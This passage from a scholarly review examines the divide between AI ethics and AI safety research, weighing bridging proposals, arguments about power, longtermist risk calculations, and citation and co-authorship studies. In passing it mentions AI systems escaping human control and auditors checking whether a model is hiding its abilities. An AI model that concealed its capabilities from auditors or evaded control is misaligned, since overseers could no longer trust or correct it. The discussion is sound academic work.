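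Misunderstanding therefore explains much of the divide only in the accounts given by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh and by Prunkl and Whittlestone, and the latter pair also listed real differences in values and beliefs. The objection is stronger against the way the papers treat power. They nearly always discuss it as something AI might affect, and seldom discuss how it affects the debate itself, for example by determining which researchers have jobs and which warnings reach a minister. Baum's 2020 comparison with the tobacco industry is the main exception. None of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions covers who benefits.

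The authors' affiliations also give critics reason to be suspicious. Baum directed an institute concerned with global catastrophes, the Future of Life Institute published Krakovna's post, and Gabriel worked at DeepMind, a company trying to build AGI. None of the eight works came from a group that campaigns for people harmed by AI, such as the Algorithmic Justice League. A proposal for common ground can be sensible even if only one side wrote it, but the other side may reasonably ask what it left out. Baum's rewriting of Crawford's article is a good example of what can be omitted.

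Affiliations are still a rough guide to which side researchers support. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted research into AI ethics and AI safety by counting everything from two conferences as ethics. Prunkl and Whittlestone presented their paper at one of those conferences, so it would count as ethics.

### Judging a danger apart from the people who warn of it

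Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher replied to the quarrels of 2023 in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. They wanted people to separate the question of how likely and serious a particular danger is from the question of what political effect talking about it has.

Suppose a landlord who wants his tenants to leave tells them the building is about to collapse. His motive is a good reason to call an independent engineer, but it doesn't justify staying without calling one. Whatever the engineer finds, the tenants can also argue about who should pay for repairs and who chooses the engineer.

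Sætra and Danaher suggested borrowing methods from ordinary risk management. A chemical company may face a spill this year and the loss of its whole business in twenty years, and competent managers plan for both. People could similarly chart each AI danger by likelihood and impact. Bias might be extremely likely but have a smaller total impact, while human extinction might be unlikely but have the largest impact possible. Each danger would then get a proportionate response.

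Such a chart would help with disputes about evidence, because people would have to state their estimates to fill it in. But it leaves out much of what the critics care about. If software causes 1,000 wrongful arrests, the chart shows the same likelihood and total whether the arrests are spread across a country or all occur in one neighborhood. It also doesn't record who earned money from the software. Sætra and Danaher acknowledged that some people regard even the choice of which risks to measure as political, and that those who suspect a sinister agenda behind talk of extinction would probably refuse to fill in the chart.

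### How many sides there are

Bristow and colleagues argue that many people fit neither of the two stereotypical camps, which they call Ethics and Alignment. Someone might expect very capable AI soon and also think that AI companies have too much power. Left-right politics and demographic differences cut across the divide, and other groups, including investors, open-source programmers and regulators, have their own interests.

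They also think the conflict stems partly from real differences. In their view, people in Alignment expect technology eventually to produce agents that nobody can control, while people in Ethics consider this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. They add that Alignment's work mostly reflects utilitarian values, while Ethics gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

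We can test how much of the dispute is about power by imagining that everyone agreed on the facts. If both sides were certain that AI could never escape human control, most of the argument about extinction would end. If both believed there was a 10 percent chance of losing control within ten years, the critics could no longer call the danger a fantasy, but they would still ask why a few companies were allowed to risk everyone's lives. So the groups have different priorities because they disagree about the facts, but much of the distrust that would remain if they agreed is about power.

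Bristow and colleagues accept much of what the critics say about companies. Talk of existential risk makes a company's product sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It can also steer lawmakers toward distant dangers and away from copyright, surveillance and low pay, or toward rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Academics who sincerely fear extinction may therefore help these companies without meaning to. Some people in Ethics want the other side to admit this, whether or not the danger is real.

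That seems a reasonable request, but the companies' interests are mixed. A company may enjoy the prestige of building something dangerous and still oppose a law meant to address the danger. OpenAI, Google and Meta, for example, opposed California's SB 1047, which was written mainly to prevent catastrophes.

The same paper is less convincing when it says that only a minority reject bridging the divide, because it gives no survey evidence. In a sign of how bad relations had become, its authors withheld some of their references, partly to protect individuals, and thanked nobody by name because the subject was so sensitive.

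Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, adds a third group, the accelerationists. They think the greatest danger is excessive caution, which could delay the benefits of AI. Häggström, a mathematician who says his heart is on the safety side, sees ethics and safety as natural allies against the accelerationists because both want developers to be careful.

Other alliances are possible. Häggström counts Yann LeCun as an accelerationist and Melanie Mitchell as an AI ethicist, yet the two argued together in a public debate in June 2023 that AI is not an existential threat. Émile Torres, Gebru's co-author, expects safety researchers to join the accelerationists as soon as they think they can control superintelligence, since both groups grew out of the same movements. Häggström used to find this absurd but now concedes there is some evidence for it. The heads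 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement on extinction and kept racing one another. Until about 2022, talk of slowing down was nearly taboo among safety researchers.

Häggström is much harder on how Gebru and Torres argue. They quoted Geoffrey Hinton as saying that the replacement of humans by digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. According to Häggström, they cut the end of Hinton's sentence, in which he said that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. The complaint is fair, because the missing words contradict the idea that Hinton didn't care about these harms.

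Häggström suggests that some AI ethicists see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups, and so find it hard to take in a danger that would kill everyone equally. He calls this speculative. Like Gebru and Torres's history of eugenics, it offers a reason why people hold a belief without showing that the belief is wrong. It also misses part of the point about power, because a small group could choose to risk a disaster that would kill everyone equally, and make money in the meantime.

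### When the future always wins

AlgorithmWatch's position is harder to classify. Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously and agree that future people matter. They object to treating AGI as inevitable and as the only subject worth discussing, and to calculations that multiply a guessed probability by an enormous number of future lives.

An invented example illustrates their concern. Suppose a regulator can pay for one of two projects. One will certainly prevent 1,000 deaths from faulty medical software, and the other will lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the extinction project saves 8,000 lives on average. If it actually lowers the chance by one in 100 million, it saves only 80 on average, and the medical project is better.

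If we also count 10 trillion future people, the extinction project saves about 10 million lives on average at the higher estimate and about 100,000 at the lower one. It comes out ahead either way, so a hundredfold mistake in the estimate no longer changes the decision, and hardly any harm to people alive today could change it either. Someone who thinks people have rights that nobody may trade away would reject the whole comparison.

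Loi and colleagues conclude that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as such methods dominate, because one way of thinking is built to override the other. This is an especially serious problem for Baum's alliance, since he admitted that a strict futurist would disregard racial bias in sentencing.

But many people who fear advanced AI don't base their case on future generations. Häggström accepts the longtermist argument but advises his side to use it less in public. He thinks the danger that AI could kill people alive today within years is reason enough to act, and he wants to stop calling it "long-term". If both sides count only people alive today, the regulator's choice again depends on how probable the danger is, and they can argue about the evidence. Loi and colleagues would still object that the probability is a guess, but they can discuss that objection with a futurist.

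They are also closer to the bridging papers than their conclusion suggests. They describe a path from human rights violations to weaker democracy, then to failures of cooperation, and then to a society that can't deal with existential threats. This resembles Kasirzadeh's account of how present harms could add up to a catastrophe. They end by hoping that today's decisions will leave institutions able to face whatever comes, which is nearly what Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wanted.

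### What the objection leaves standing

The objection most weakens proposals that depend on trust. Prunkl and Whittlestone hoped that stating assumptions would reduce hostility, but a critic who thinks a company is using safety to avoid accountability won't be reassured when the company states its assumptions clearly. Such a critic would be just as wary of any company that joined Baum's societalists.

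Redefining terms has the same limitation. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that AI safety should cover all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, which would include work on bias and privacy. This definition would answer people who feel excluded by the word "safety", but it wouldn't give them any of the money or the seats at meetings that now go to other kinds of safety research.

The objection about power is much weaker against the argument that the two sides share technical problems. The edit that Karvonen and Marks used to remove hiring bias works the same way no matter who funded the research behind it. But Raji and Dobbe's objection still applies, because no such tool helps people who object to a system's purpose.

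With this kind of limit in mind, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between bridging communities, worldviews and problems, and argue only for bridging problems. They compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and visible harms, and the safety papers more with risks anticipated from AI's capabilities. Both covered transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The comparison used only titles and abstracts, so it shows that the two fields share subjects but can't show that the same solutions work for both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that when groups merely share a conference or divide up the work, one can borrow the other's language as cover without changing what it does.

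Limited policy agreements also survive the objection, because people can support a rule without trusting each other's motives. The DAIR statement attacked the pause letter as fearmongering but agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including measures to help people tell real media from synthetic, which the same researchers had proposed in 2021. The statement also called for companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and futurists who want governments to inspect advanced systems could support that.

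The two sides can agree on a policy and still disagree about who should have the power to carry it out. Both might support a law requiring outside audits of AI models but disagree about who may do them. A futurist would want engineers who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, and many of those engineers have worked for AI companies or taken grants from the same few funders. The critics would want auditors who don't depend on that money, and a role for the workers and job applicants affected by the system. A law could meet both sides' demands, but only if they discuss it before the companies start choosing their own auditors.

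## Who cited the papers and how each community received them

The bridging papers could bring presentists and futurists together only if people on both sides read them. Citations are the easiest evidence of readership to count, although many people read papers without citing them, and some authors cite papers they have barely read.

### What the citation counts measure

In May 2026 Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 28 citations for Baum's 2018 paper, or about three a year over the almost nine years it had been online.

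Crossref counts a citation when the publisher of the citing work submits its reference list and an entry matches the paper. It usually misses a bachelor's thesis in a university library or an essay that its authors posted online. Google Scholar searches the web for anything that looks scholarly, so it finds more of these, but it sometimes counts two versions of the same article. Scopus and Web of Science cover the journals and conferences that their editors select. A paper can therefore have different totals on the same day, and it makes no sense to compare one paper's Crossref total with another's Google Scholar total.

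In November 2025 the publisher's page for *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* listed five works that cite it, all from 2023 or 2024. They include articles on AI hype, on public opinion about military AI and on why businesses adopt AI, as well as Sætra and Danaher's article on short-term and long-term risks. The list is incomplete, since Prunkl and Whittlestone cited the comment in 2020 and don't appear on it. But people were still citing the comment after the release of ChatGPT, some of them in fields far from the original dispute.

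### How four later works used the papers

Authors who cite a paper may mention it in passing, build on its argument or criticize it. Four works that discuss the dispute directly include examples of all three. These works probably aren't typical, because someone writing about business software has less reason to examine the argument closely.

Prunkl and Whittlestone cited both Baum's paper and Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's, first as evidence that two hostile camps existed and then as examples of the loose wording they wanted to correct. They shared the earlier writers' aim, and their criticism was friendly. It did not weaken Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's main argument, because present choices can affect later ones even if "long-term" is badly defined.

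*What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence* (Reddel, 2020) is a bachelor's thesis written at Radboud University in the Netherlands. One of its two uses of the papers is a passing reference in a footnote, which makes little difference to the thesis. After listing job losses as a near-term concern, Reddel cites Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh to say that some researchers also consider job losses a long-term concern.

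But Reddel also set out to continue their work. He named Baum, Cave, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Whittlestone as researchers trying to reconcile the two sides, and offered to help by applying path dependence to one example, how much AI developers should share. He divided openness into eleven parts, five technical (such as source code, data and safety techniques) and six strategic (such as an organization's goals, its forecasts and the timing of its releases). Developers can be open about some of these parts and secretive about others, and can change their minds, so he pictured the field as moving through a space with eleven dimensions.

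He described this movement with models in which someone draws balls from an urn. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. If you put each ball back after drawing it, the chance of drawing red is always one half, whatever you drew before. In a Pólya process, you put the ball back and add another of the same color. If the first ball is red, the chance that the second is red rises to two thirds, and if the second is red too, the chance for the third is three quarters. Luck in the first few draws can decide which color fills most of the urn.

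Reddel concluded that AI development was biased toward openness and could get stuck at a point where developers share everything. He thought both sides should want to prevent this, because openness helps people misuse AI now and could speed up a race toward superintelligence. He recommended sharing as much as possible about safety techniques, organizations' goals and the members of ethics boards, and as little as possible about science, source code, data and development tools.

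Many presentists would reject the advice about data. In 2023, Gebru and her colleagues at DAIR called for companies to disclose what they train their models on, and people who study bias often need to see the training data to explain a model's bias. So even in Reddel's own example, one side would have to give up something important. The drift toward openness also looks less certain than it did in January 2020. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training data, citing competition as well as safety. A company with a valuable product has good reason to keep its details secret, whatever researchers' habits are.

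Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, cited Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh in a reply to the *Nature* editorial on AI doomsday and a *Washington Post* article about elite universities' interest in the subject. They complained that these critics seemed to think nobody could worry about two things at once. As an example of how the two kinds of risk connect, they said that if algorithms that addict people to their devices are adding to a mental health crisis, society will find it harder to deal with every other threat.

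This requires only that people be in poor mental health when the next threat arrives, not that anything become locked in. Three months later, Price used the argument about path dependence in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which he wrote alone.

Price and Connelly wrote mostly about how unlikely a disaster has to be before people can safely ignore it. They recalled the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real risk was about one in 100. For AI, Price and Connelly suggested a standard closer to commercial aviation's. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in 10 million per flight. They regarded this as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk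 from AI that could wipe out humanity.

This is a good argument against dismissing a danger that seems improbable, but it is unlikely to persuade many presentists. Airlines know their accident rate from the many flights they have flown. Nobody can show that the risk of extinction from AI is below one in 10 million, so by this standard nobody could ever set the danger aside. The same reasoning would keep many other speculative disasters on the agenda. Price and Connelly also offered the link between addictive algorithms and later threats as an illustration, without giving evidence of how strong that link is.

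Three of these four works came from people close to Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh. Price had been academic director of both Cambridge centers where they worked, Connelly was running one of them, and Whittlestone was at the other. Reddel is the only clear case here of an outsider taking up the argument. A similar conclusion also doesn't prove that the papers influenced someone. Häggström blames the conflict mostly on misunderstandings, but he could have concluded that just from watching the debate.

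### An effective altruist and an ethics institute

In 2020 a commentator in the effective altruism movement and an AI ethics institute in Montreal each published a favorable summary of Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper, though only the commentator raised objections to it.

The effective altruist commentator strongly agreed that researchers should make their beliefs explicit, but doubted that they were neglecting important long-term effects of current systems. The commentator could not see how unfair algorithms or new privacy norms would still matter in several centuries, let alone millions of years. If Prunkl and Whittlestone meant only effects lasting decades or a century or two, the commentator was not very worried about researchers neglecting them. But the commentator had not spent much time on these questions and was willing to be persuaded.

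This is a serious objection, and better definitions can't resolve it. Answering it requires the same evidence about how effects last that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh need to support their argument.

The commentator also doubted that people who want to help the worst-off first would necessarily work on AI and social justice. They might try to prevent extinction instead, if they gave future people equal weight and thought death was worse than the injustices they could otherwise reduce. Preventing a catastrophe might also prevent a lasting tyranny, under which many people would suffer as much as the worst-off do today. The correction is fair, but it depends on premises that many presentists reject, especially the premise that we owe as much to people who may never exist as to people who are suffering now.

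Even the choice of a neutral name was disputed. Prunkl and Whittlestone called everyone trying to make AI safe and beneficial "the AI ethics and society community". The commentator thought this left out technical safety work, and preferred "AI safety and governance". An AI ethicist could object that this name leaves out ethics.

In other online discussions, effective altruists used the bridging papers as a handy reference. When asked whether near-term and long-term work conflict, one person said there was plenty of common ground and listed works by Baum, by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, and by Stix and Maas. Another wanted to know what "near-term AI ethics" meant and quoted Prunkl and Whittlestone's account of how people use the term, which the two had written to criticize that usage.

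The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI ethics, praised the paper throughout its *Research summary* (2020), calling it "much needed". The institute thought that the division between near-term and long-term concerns was artificial, that each group oversimplified the other's work, and that this made relevant research harder to find. It particularly liked having concrete language that the groups could use to discuss each other's work, because it had run public consultations with people from very different backgrounds.

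The institute had less reason than the effective altruist to ask how long the effects of current systems last, because someone who already wants to stop biased sentencing doesn't need to know whether it will matter centuries from now. A short summary is meant to inform readers, so the lack of objections is weak evidence that the institute agreed with the whole paper.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also reached an ethics audience by presenting the paper at the AAAI/ACM conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took 833 of their ethics papers from that conference and 937 from the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, but the titles and abstracts they compared seldom mention earlier works by name. Someone would have to check the reference lists to learn how often papers from the fairness conference cited the bridging papers.

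### Similar subjects, separate authors

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety and ethics papers were becoming more alike. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. They then compared each year's safety papers with that year's ethics papers, and the average similarity rose over time. They also compared each field's papers with the other field's overall average, and found that safety papers were moving toward ethics rather than the reverse.

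Some of this similarity may be superficial. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers increasingly write with AI tools, which make their prose more alike. The spread of chatbots also gave both groups the same products to study, so they could have arrived at the same subjects without reading each other.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

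They classified a paper as safety if it matched only safety terms, as ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and as mixed if it matched both. They classified each author by adding up the matches in all of that author's papers. Most of the network analysis covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
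| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

The terms are a crude guide to what a paper is about. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, so a paper on testing hiring software for bias could count as mixed. In a trial on 225 papers, the false-positive rate was 41 percent for the safety terms and 56 percent for the ethics terms. The language model's decisions about which papers to keep matched human readers' decisions more than 90 percent of the time, but the labels still depended on the terms.

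Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1 percent of the links between co-authors were within the same group. They concluded that more than four in five collaborations were between authors who worked only on safety or only on ethics. That is surprising because just over half of the authors were mixed, though the study's other figures may explain it.

Roytburg and Miller reported that 73.5 percent of the links involving a safety author were with another safety author, that 68.2 percent of the links involving an ethics author were with another ethics author, and that 83.1 percent of all links were within a group. If all the other links were between safety and ethics authors, then for every 100 links involving a safety author, 73.5 would be within safety and 26.5 would be with ethics authors. The 68.2 percent figure would then require about 56.8 links within ethics. That makes 130.3 links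 within a group out of 156.8, which matches the reported 83.1 percent without counting any links to a separate mixed group. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem either to have left the mixed authors out of this result or to have assigned each of them to one side. If they left them out, they removed the people most likely to work with both groups.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the two fields depended on a few authors to connect them. They paired safety authors with ethics authors and traced the shortest chain of co-authors between the two in each pair. The best-connected 1 percent of authors accounted for 58.0 percent of these chains, and the best-connected 5 percent for 88.1 percent. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5 percent still accounted for 86.4 percent. So nearly all of this dependence comes from the general pattern of collaboration,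 in which a few people have a great many co-authors, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

The lengths of the chains are better evidence of a gap. Only 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author had a chain of five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were assigned at random. But the figure was 15.0 percent for pairs of ethics authors and 23.6 percent for pairs of safety authors. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

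None of this can show what effect the bridging papers had. The data begins in 2020, when four of the eight were already out, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Roytburg and Miller also combined all the years into one network, which hides any change in the gap. The field was growing quickly, from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024 by their count, so many authors may have been newcomers who had never heard of the earlier dispute. A safety researcher could also read Baum, start to take bias more seriously and still write with the same colleagues.

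Roytburg and Miller want the two fields to share tests, conferences and methods, but they cite none of the eight bridging papers. They do cite later articles that Cave and Prunkl co-wrote on other subjects. This is only one reference list, but it shows that people can study the divide and propose ways to close it without drawing on the earlier attempts.

A better test of the papers' influence would compare researchers who cited one of them with similar researchers who did not, looking at whom each group worked with before and after. Even then, people who cite a paper about cooperation were probably already more willing to cooperate.
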